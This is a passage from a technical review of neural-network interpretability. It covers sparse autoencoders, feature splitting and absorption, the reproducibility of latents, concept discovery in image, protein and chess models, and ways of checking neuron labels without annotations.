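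The decoder weights lead from a latent back to neurons. For neuron j, the reconstruction is

x̂_j = Σ_i W_ji f_i + b_j

where W_ji is the decoder weight from latent i to neuron j. Reading down a column gives the neurons that one latent raises or lowers. Reading along a row gives the latents that affect one neuron, which can explain why the neuron is polysemantic. In the table, neuron 1 has the row (1, −0.5, −0.5), so concept A raises it and the other two lower it. For the two invented husky neurons whose difference revealed eye colour, a latent for blue eyes could have a weight of −0.71 on the first and 0.71 on the second.

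The encoder weights answer a different question, because they determine which activations make the latent active. The two sets of weights need not match.

### Larger dictionaries and finer latents

A larger dictionary can have finer latents. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it is the main reason to hope that SAEs can find concepts finer than the hierarchy's lowest classes. For example, a small dictionary might have a latent for dogs, a larger one for huskies, and a still larger one for blue-eyed huskies.

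However, a finer latent may be only a combination of broader ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents could cover these, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each coloured shape, with only one active at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the two separate latents and √2 ≈ 1.41 for one latent pointing between them. The reconstruction is the same, so training favours the combination even though it adds no information.

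To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first one. The first SAE was trained on the language model GPT-2 and had 49,152 latents, while the meta-SAE had 2,304. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

They then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts came from. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts are therefore informative, though they account for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

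A latent for blue-eyed huskies could similarly be a combination of "husky" and "blue eyes". Finding it would show that the layer contains the information, but not whether the network represents blue-eyed huskies as a separate concept.

### Absorption

Training a sparse autoencoder to use few latents can also make its latents for general concepts miss cases they should cover. In absorption, a specific latent activates instead of the general one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may be inactive on "lion" because another latent responds to that word.

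A small example shows why training favours this. Let a layer have two coordinates, one for dogs in general and one for whatever distinguishes huskies. A husky is then (1, 1) and any other dog is (1, 0). Two dictionaries reconstruct both perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latent | Direction | Other dog | Husky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "dog" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Separate | "husky" | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
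| Absorbed | "dog" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbed | "husky" | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 |

For a husky, the L1 penalty is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with absorbed ones. The encoder can produce the absorbed version by giving the "dog" latent a weight of 1 on the dog feature and −1 on the husky feature, so that the latent is 1 for other dogs and 0 for huskies. In a TopK SAE with k = 1, only the absorbed version can reconstruct a husky.

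The "dog" latent now means "dog, except huskies". Its exemplars would all show dogs, so nobody looking at them would notice the exception. Its decoder direction is the same in both dictionaries, so the exception can't be detected from that either.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied the problem using the first letters of words. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, repeated the test on 36 SAEs of the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE with about 4,000 latents, the latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens (words or pieces of words) that start with the letter. Another latent, for "st", responded to 306 of them instead, such as "stasis".

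The "st" latent is not simply a finer version of the "s" latent, since 44% of the tokens it responds to don't start with s. Some, such as "estanding" and "RestController", contain "st" later in the token. Across all the SAEs, about half of the tokens that absorbing latents responded to didn't start with the letter in question. The dog and husky example is therefore too simple, because absorption often happens where two concepts merely overlap. For example, a latent for blue eyes could respond in place of a latent for huskies in some cases.

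Absorption depends heavily on how many latents may be active at once. Zhang and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents. For each letter, they identified a small set of parent latents for the whole letter and child latents for parts of it:

| Active latents per token | Share of the letter's tokens where only a child is active | Chance that the parent is active when a child is | Letters that the main parent latent covers |
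|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 41% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 4% | 91% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0% | 99% | 8.9 |

Here, a latent covers a letter if it is active on at least half of that letter's tokens. Absorption is common with 40 active latents and gone with 640, but at 640 the parent latent covers about nine letters, so it is no longer specific to any one of them. The middle setting works best for letters, but another concept may need a different one.

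### Keeping both levels with nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to keep the general and the specific latents. It orders its latents and trains several dictionaries at once, where each smaller one is the first part of the next. Every one of them has to reconstruct the activations on its own:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + sparsity terms

where x̂_m uses only the first m latents.

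In the husky example, suppose the first dictionary contains only the "dog" latent. If this latent is inactive on huskies, the first reconstruction is (0, 0) and its squared error is 2, whereas if it is active, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is 1. So the extra term penalises the absorbed version. The full dictionary can then add the "husky" latent for the missing part.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on artificial data in which the correct parents and children are known. In a standard SAE, a parent latent was inactive whenever one of its children was active, but the nested SAE avoided this.

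*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises a benchmark on Gemma-2-2B in which nested SAEs also had substantially less absorption and splitting than other types, with competitive reconstruction. But nested training takes more computation, and a second run may not find the same latents. Nested training also gives general latents to whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, which may not be the categories a person would choose.

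### Comparing latents with label trees

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether latents match the ImageNet tree. They used DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and trained one SAE with 12,288 latents on each of its 40 layers. For each latent, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the lowest node of the tree that contains them all. Two measures describe the match:

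- *Height* is the average number of steps from the classes up to that node.
- *Coverage* is the number of classes on the list divided by the number of classes under the node.

In layer 24, most latents responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. One exception responded to seven of ImageNet's 59 bird classes, giving it a coverage of 7/59, or 0.119. Ninety latents in layer 36 responded to several classes and had a coverage of exactly 1. They matched groups such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. Olson and colleagues' measurements show that later layers align better with the tree, although they write the opposite in their discussion.

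These 90 latents are good evidence that an SAE can recover categories above the leaves without labels. But they make up under 1% of the dictionary, and full coverage is easier for small categories such as "whale", which has only two classes under it, grey whale and killer whale.

A latent can be meaningful and still have low coverage. A latent for blue eyes might be active on huskies and Siamese cats, and the lowest node above both contains so many other animals that coverage would be close to zero. If the latent were active only on blue-eyed huskies, it would count as a single-class latent with a coverage of 1, even though it divides the class. Coverage can therefore confirm that a latent matches the tree, but it can't identify concepts outside the tree or below its leaves.

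In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) instead built a tree from the latents themselves by checking which ones tend to be active on the same texts. They found 114,762 parent-child pairs in an SAE with 131,072 latents. One chain runs from food through potatoes to hash browns, and another from music through jazz to John Coltrane.

Not every such pair reflects meaning, because a latent that is active on a large share of all inputs will contain many others by chance. Zhang and colleagues placed each latent under the smallest latent that was active on at least 70% of its tokens. When the upper latent was active on less than 1% of all tokens, the lower one was a kind of the upper one in 70% of the tested pairs. This was true of only 3% of pairs when the upper latent was active on more than 10% of tokens. The latents for Reuters and CNN, for example, sat under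 a narrow latent for news media. But 87% of the latents that had an upper latent sat under one that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

Starting from human categories and looking for matching latents worked much worse. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of categories where one contains the other, such as weekdays and time words, and looked for the smallest latent that covered most of each. The two latents were nested in the same way in only 0.8% of cases. In 39% of cases both categories led to the same latent, so the finer one had no suitable latent of its own. Much of this test used spelling patterns such as "st" within "s", so it is weak evidence of how SAEs treat breeds of dog.

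### Would another SAE find the same units?

If latents are to reveal concepts nobody thought of, it matters whether they depend on training choices. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The Einstein latent suggests that the latents of large dictionaries are often not atomic.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Reconstruction should improve if a latent represents something the smaller SAE lacks, and get worse if the smaller SAE already represents it, because the same information then counts twice. They found latents of both kinds. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half that size, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Smaller SAEs miss some concepts and larger ones combine others, so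 the researchers conclude that no single size gives a canonical set of latents.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs learn the same latents when only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, changes. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. An algorithm then paired latents one to one across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

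Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss a concept that another run would find, so the lack of a latent for blue eyes would be weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent them.

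Two replies from 2026 accept these findings but interpret them differently. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run or almost none. Removing stable latents harmed reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% against 11%).

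They also argue that the unstable latents are not just noise. Two SAEs can cover the same plane with different pairs of axes, so that no axis in one matches an axis in the other. In their data, the unstable latents of different runs lay in similar regions. But these regions had an effective dimension of around 60% of the layer's, so some overlap would occur by chance.

As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed the activations about as well as a normal one. But this method may lose rare concepts, since unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Concepts finer than the hierarchy's leaf classes are rare almost by definition.

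Peng and colleagues defend the idea of atomic units more directly. They assume that a model builds its representation of each text by adding up a few directions from a fixed set. They then prove that a well-trained SAE with m latents finds concept i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where p_i is the share of texts with the concept, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all concepts rarer than the m-th most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common concepts and add rarer ones.

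Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger one. General concepts that had disappeared through splitting also came back. For example, the match for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that absorption fades when more latents can be active.

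The disagreement is partly about how to interpret similar numbers. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that they shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. They present this as strong agreement because an older method for finding directions reached at most 15%. Paulo and Belrose consider 30% and 42% low because they kept the training data the same. The two studies also used different settings, which can affect the overlap. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and more active latents both reduce the overlap between seeds, so loosening the sparsity to avoid absorption may make the latents less reproducible.

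None of these experiments on seeds or dictionary sizes used images. For a fine-grained visual concept, the safest course is to train several SAEs and check whether the same latent, or at least the same group of directions, appears repeatedly.

### Concepts that two latents share

A concept without its own latent may still appear where two latents overlap. Zhang and colleagues first show this with classes of photographs. In one SAE trained on DINOv3 embeddings, the best single latent for tench, a fish, had an F1 of 0.446, and requiring five latents to be active together raised it to 0.768.

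They then looked for overlaps without starting from a class. They chose 120 pairs of latents from their SAEs of Gemma-2-2B that were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For each pair, they collected the tokens that activate both latents and described them in two stages:

1. A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, saw 30 tokens from the overlap and 30 similar tokens from outside it. It wrote a rule of at most 20 words, or answered that there was no clear pattern.
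2. In a separate query, the model saw only the rule and picked out the tokens that satisfied it from a new sample. The F1 of its choices shows how well the rule describes the overlap.

The rule had an F1 above 0.7 for 37 of the 120 pairs (31%). A language model then looked at each latent's tokens and judged how the overlap related to them. It judged 14 overlaps to be the evident common meaning of the two latents and 16 others to capture only part of what the latents share. In one of the 14, a latent for ancient peoples and places and a latent for words such as "archaic" overlapped in words about ancient times.

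In the remaining 7 pairs, the model found nothing in common between the latents, but the places where both were active fit a clear concept. In one pair, one latent responds to forms of "add" and its translations, and the other to verbs for arranging and sorting. Both are active on verbs that mean add, insert, attach, remove or delete, and the rule for these verbs had an F1 of 0.94. In another pair, both latents were active on chemical elements, metals and minerals, with an F1 of 0.78.

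The F1 scores are the stronger part of this evidence, because a wrong rule would pick the wrong tokens. But they overstate how well broad rules work, because the new samples contained a fixed number of tokens from inside and outside the overlap, and tokens from outside are far more common in reality. When Zhang and colleagues applied the 37 rules to a separate set of tokens, the average F1 was only 0.39. On average, 41% of the tokens a rule accepted were in its overlap. "Verbs for adding or removing" may therefore be a fair summary of one overlap but not a precise label for it.

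The count of seven is much less certain because it depends on the language model's judgement of what two latents have in common. Zhang and colleagues report that a similar judgement, whether an overlap "captures what A and B share", was "yes" for 38% of the well-described overlaps and 37% of the others, so it did not help identify which overlaps had a good rule. A person might also see a connection between adding things and arranging them that the model missed. A better test of novelty would show people the tokens of each latent separately and ask them to predict which new words activate both.

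## Have these methods found concepts that the labels lacked?

A claim that a method found a concept outside the labels can mean three things. The first is recovery, in which researchers hide labels they already have and check whether the method finds the same concepts without them. The second is finding something that people know well but nobody annotated, such as nail streaks in skin photographs labelled only with diagnoses. The third and most ambitious is discovery, in which the concept is new to experts and later evidence confirms it. There is good evidence for recovery but much less for discovery, and the closest example of discovery comes from chess.

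### Recovering hidden labels

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs trained on photographs without labels recover labelled classes of object. They ran ImageNet photographs through DINOv3, with each photograph divided into 256 patches, and trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the last layer's activations. They then ran ADE20K's annotated photographs through the same network and looked for the latent that best matched each class.

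Their main score is average precision (AP). They rank all patches by how strongly they activate the latent. For each patch that shows the class, they calculate the share of patches up to and including that one that show the class. AP is the average of these shares. If only the first and third patches show a toilet, the AP of a "toilet" latent is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Coverage is the share of classes for which the best latent has an AP of at least 0.3. Purity is the share of a latent's 16 strongest patches that show the class.

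Beattie and colleagues compared SAEs with three older methods. K-means assigns each patch to one of 16,384 clusters. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. SemiNMF adds up learned directions with non-negative weights, much as an SAE does.

| Method | Mean AP | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
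| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Basic SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

The SAEs clearly recover more classes. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, which had 16,384 candidate latents for each class, while PCA had 256 directions. But k-means also had 16,384 clusters and still had the lowest AP, so the number of candidates does not explain the whole gap. K-means probably splits a common class over many clusters, each of them pure but containing only part of the class.

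Even the best SAE had no latent for 42% of the classes at the fairly lenient cut-off of 0.3. Coverage also depended on the network, falling to 9.2% when Beattie and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, a model trained on pictures and text.

The test also used ADE20K's labels to pick the best latent for each class, so it shows that matching latents exist, but not that someone without the labels could find them among the 16,384.

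The same approach recovered body parts of fish. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on about 56,300 photographs of fish, then tested them on 4,600 others in which annotators had outlined ten body parts. Seven of the ten had a latent with an AP of at least 0.3, and the examples include latents for the head, dorsal fin and eye. Parts that cover fewer patches were harder to recover, which suggests that rare concepts, including most of those finer than a dataset's classes, may be hard to recover too.

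### Ranking latents by a question

A test on butterflies came closer to how a scientist might use an SAE. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are two species that have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists know a few subtle traits that separate them. Beattie and colleagues used three pairs of lookalike subspecies, with labels for the subspecies but none for the traits. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in a photograph and ranked the latents by

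selectivity = | 2 · AUC − 1 |

where AUC measures how well the latent separates the two subspecies. A selectivity of 0 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation in either direction.

One of the researchers, an expert on these butterflies, examined the five highest-ranked latents for each pair. The top latent matched a known trait for all three pairs: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the hindwing rays, and the position of a red patch on the forewing. For each pair, three to five of the top five latents matched known traits. The ranking also exposed a labelling error, because the supposed *melpomene* that activated the ray latent most strongly was an *erato*.

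A new trait would appear among the remaining latents, up to two in five. But if one museum had supplied most of the photographs of one subspecies, a latent for the background would also have high selectivity. Beattie and colleagues do not claim to have found any new traits and leave that to future work with biologists.

### Familiar concepts that nobody annotated

Some of the clearest examples came from people studying neurons by hand. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a family of neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, although ImageNet has no class for curves. Each neuron responds most strongly to a certain orientation, and when the researchers rotated a drawn curve, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew. This test is much stronger evidence than a set of exemplars because the drawings contain nothing but a curve. The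 researchers also traced how the network builds these neurons from earlier ones that detect lines.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, showed people the pictures that most activate certain neurons near the end of a classifier. For each neuron and class, they judged whether the neuron responded to the object itself or to something that tends to appear with it, such as the background. ImageNet's labels don't include this information. The judgements, made from a handful of pictures, also held for many others that activate the same neurons.

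Language models also have groupings that standard annotations lack. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) clustered BERT's activations for words in context and compared the clusters with existing linguistic tags, such as parts of speech. Some clusters, including kinds of animals and demographic groups, matched none of these tag sets. The clusters are based on patterns across a layer, so they do not show that any single neuron represents the concept.

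People already understood all of these concepts, and only the label lists lacked them. The same is true of the labels that LINE's language model writes, such as "weightlifting".

### Missing entries in a protein database

Proteins are a better place to look for discoveries because biologists have not finished cataloguing them. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, one database of short functional patterns had only about 350 entries as of 2025, partly because identifying each pattern takes a lot of laboratory work.

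In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a model trained to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They used its smallest version, with six layers of 320 neurons, and trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each layer. They compared neurons and latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts curate by hand. They counted a neuron or latent as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

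| | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Most matches in any layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Matches as a share of units | 14% | 25% |
| Distinct concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

There are 32 times as many latents as neurons, so the rise from 46 matching units to 2,548 less than doubles the share that match. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is more informative. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because when Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no latent matched any of the more complex biological concepts. Hundreds of latents still matched individual types of amino acid, which an SAE can pick up from the sequences without the model having learned anything.

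Many latents are finer than the database's labels. One responds to just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Measured by amino acid, it finds only 1.1% of the domain and would fail as a match. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the latent is active anywhere in it, which raises the figure to 100%. This keeps precise latents from being rejected, but the labels they match are too broad.

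A latent can also match a label but respond to a broader concept. Three latents matched one type of barrel-shaped protein structure, but only one, with an F1 of 0.998, was specific to it. The other two, with F1s of 0.793 and 0.611, responded to similar barrels in general.

Fewer than 20% of latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept. To describe the others, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet information about proteins that activate a latent to different degrees. They tested its descriptions by having it predict how strongly other proteins would activate the same latent. Across 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. One description identified the hexapeptide beta helix, a spiral structure that Swiss-Prot does not annotate. However, the language model also had access to the database's notes on the proteins it was judging, so it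 could draw on a lot of existing biological knowledge.

Some apparent mistakes were due to labels missing from the database. One latent responds to a single amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. InterPro also confirmed a missing label for a second latent, which responds to a type of protein-cutting domain. In both cases, InterPro confirms that the pattern is somewhere in the protein, but not that it is exactly where the latent is active.

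These are known concepts with missing annotations. Simon and Zou also proposed locations where certain bacterial enzymes bind sugar compounds and magnesium. In one enzyme with labelled binding sites, the latent is active right next to each site, and they assumed the same is true of related enzymes. They say confirming the sites would take further work.

It is also unclear whether biologists need an SAE to find such gaps. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, suggests that BLAST, a standard tool for finding proteins with similar sequences, could probably supply the same annotations. The reviewers asked why BLAST had not already been used to annotate the Nudix protein. The latent adds something only if this older, simpler tool fails on that protein.

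Later work has produced more candidates. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for latents linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The latents pointed to known stabilising features, such as disulfide bonds, and to some amino acids whose role nobody had described. The paper calls these amino acids candidates, and they will remain so until someone replaces one in the laboratory and measures whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature.

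### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for ideas that human players lack. Each concept they look for is a direction in one of its layers, so the results say little about single neurons. The search has four steps:

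1. They collect positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength prefer different moves. Such positions probably involve something that the network learned late.
2. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For each position, they compare the continuation it chose with worse ones that it rejected, and look for a direction v, with most of its weights at zero, that separates the two.
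3. They train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify the concept. They keep the concept only if this student improves on new positions of the same kind, and more than it does after training on random positions.
4. They keep only directions that fit AlphaZero's own games better than human games.

In the second step, v has to satisfy

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every move t

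where z⁺ and z⁻ are the layer's activations along the chosen and the rejected continuation. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

The third step removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest. In the fourth step, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from each kind of game through the network and measured how well the main patterns of activation from each set could reproduce v. This measures novelty only indirectly, because a grandmaster might understand an idea well but seldom reach a position that calls for it.

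Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

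| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 46%. But the numbers are small (the fourth improved by one puzzle), and the later puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions. When the student network trained on a single concept, it also improved at random positions, though by less, so the grandmasters may have learned something about AlphaZero's general style.

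A puzzle for one of the concepts illustrates what might be new. AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, which in one continuation makes it worth giving up the queen for two lesser pieces several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

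Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn is an old idea. They think AlphaZero is novel in how it combines familiar ideas and when it uses them, for instance by valuing space and active pieces above material. This is partly supported by the grandmasters, who called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural". But Schut and colleagues describe the concept only loosely, as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. A lot of good chess fits that description, so it would not help another player decide which positions show the concept.

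Another concept, favouring space over winning back a lost pawn, did not transfer. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar puzzle afterwards.

### Words for concepts that have none

Schut and colleagues avoided having to name concepts by teaching them with examples. Most other methods have to produce a word, and often take it from an existing list. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an SAE on CLIP's image activations, then names each latent by comparing it with CLIP's embeddings of a large vocabulary. The SAE can find a pattern that has no word, but the naming step will still give it the closest word in the vocabulary.

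Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. A good new word should be general enough to reuse in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

Researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. Using one of the words in a prompt controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. People already have the concepts of length and variety, so these experiments mainly show that a new word can control a model, not that a person could learn an unfamiliar concept from it. To learn one, a person would need examples or a definition, which the grandmasters' puzzles were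 meant to provide.

### Are SAEs better suited to unknown concepts?

SAEs have a mixed record. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that an SAE's usefulness depends on whether the user already knows the concept. Simpler methods usually work better for detecting or controlling a concept the user can name, but an SAE can supply a list of candidates when the user doesn't know which concept to look for.

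Two large evaluations tested SAEs on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the language model's own activations, even when examples were scarce or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that several simple methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting also worked better than an SAE for making a model write about a chosen concept. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

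Peng and colleagues find the detection results unsurprising because an SAE reconstructs activations only approximately. Its latents therefore contain less information than the activations themselves, which gives a probe on the original activations an advantage.

Their main example for unknown concepts is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on headline embeddings, selected the latents that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than of those from other methods, including prompting a language model directly, and raters found the SAE's hypotheses more helpful.

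Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A researcher listing concepts to probe for would have been unlikely to include "rabbit".

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if a researcher could not have specified it in advance as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar. "Surprise" would count if nobody had expected it to predict clicks. Most of their successes therefore involve ordinary concepts in unexpected roles. These findings are useful, but they don't show that SAEs can find concepts that experts lack.

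Their best argument is that a latent's errors matter less once it has suggested a concept, because people can then label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. A latent for surprise may miss too many surprising headlines to be a useful detector and still lead to a correct hypothesis. Labeling the data directly protects against false suggestions, but it can't reveal concepts that the SAE missed. The SAE probably does miss some, since a second SAE trained on the same data often learns latents that the first one lacks.

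Peng and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that the most important tasks involve known concepts, such as making a language model flatter its users less. They answer that many fields, from medicine to the social sciences, have questions where the relevant concept is unknown. The second is that the division is too neat, because SAEs have started to do well on some known concepts too. They largely accept this, and the 2026 version of the paper drops the words "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the end of the original title.

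The two bodies of evidence also compare SAEs with different methods. For known concepts, the other methods had labelled examples or the name of the concept. A fair test of discovery has to compare SAEs with other ways of generating candidates, as Movva and colleagues did with headlines and Beattie and colleagues did with ADE20K. SAEs did better in both tests, although the ADE20K test covered only classes that people had already labelled.

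## How can a label be checked when no annotated data contains it?

Testing the label "floppy ears" requires knowing which pictures show floppy ears. If annotators had marked the ears in every dog picture, one could simply calculate an IoU or a correlation between their marks and the neuron's activations. Without the marks, that information has to come from somewhere else.

Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 ways of evaluating labels and found that nearly all of them compare a neuron's activations across a set of inputs with values for how clearly each input shows the concept. When annotations are missing, a model or a person has to supply those values, and their mistakes affect the evaluation.

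### Predicting activations from the label

In simulation, a second model reads the label and predicts how active the neuron will be on each input. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the activations a:

corr = Σ (a_i − ā)(p_i − p̄) / (n · σ_a · σ_p)

where ā and p̄ are the averages over the n inputs, and σ_a and σ_p the standard deviations. Bills and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 for language models, with one language model predicting the activations inside another. The SigLIP correlations reported earlier for LINE and CSP apply the same test to images, as Oikarinen and Weng proposed. In effect, SigLIP annotates the pictures.

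The test works only if SigLIP can recognise the concept. If it gives blue-eyed and brown-eyed huskies the same scores, "husky" and "blue-eyed husky" will get about the same correlation, whichever is right. A wrong label from CLIP-Dissect can also pass if SigLIP makes the same mistake as CLIP, such as confusing stripes with zebras.

Running a language model on every input takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a sample in which half the inputs are the neuron's strongest and half are random. This favours labels that are too broad. Suppose a neuron is active only on huskies but is labelled "dog". In a sample of 25 husky pictures and 25 random ones from ImageNet, where about 12% of the classes are dogs, the label is wrong for only about three pictures. The correlation between the label and the neuron's activity is about 0.89 in this sample, but only about 0.09 over the whole dataset,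 because most of the dogs are not huskies.

### Drawing the concept

The CoSy benchmark, which Zaigrajew and colleagues used to test LINE, replaces annotations with generated pictures of the label and compares them with a control set of ordinary photographs. Besides AUC, it has a second score, the mean activation difference (MAD):

MAD = (μ_drawn − μ_control) / σ_control

where μ is the mean activation on each set and σ_control the standard deviation on the control set.

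CoSy assumes that the generator can depict the concept and that the neuron responds to generated images as it does to photographs. It also treats every control photograph as lacking the concept, which is often false. Suppose that a neuron is equally active on all dogs and inactive on everything else, and that the control photographs come from ImageNet. Generated images of dogs activate the neuron more than the 88% of controls without a dog and tie with the rest, which gives an AUC of 0.94. Generated images of poodles give the same AUC, so CoSy cannot detect that "poodle" is too narrow.

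The choice of generator also affects the results. Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE's generator from Stable Diffusion XL, which CoSy also uses, to FLUX.1. LINE's AUC on CoSy fell on all six networks, from an average of 0.95 to 0.93, and its MAD fell from 3.71 to 3.41. The correlation with SigLIP's scores, which doesn't depend on generated images, barely changed (0.047 against 0.046).

Some of LINE's labels probably suit the way Stable Diffusion XL renders them. A worse search with FLUX.1 is an unlikely explanation, because in a separate test on one network, the labels it found activated the neurons about as strongly as the others did. The effect is small compared with LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect, which scored 0.84. Still, a label should also pass with a generator that wasn't used to find it.

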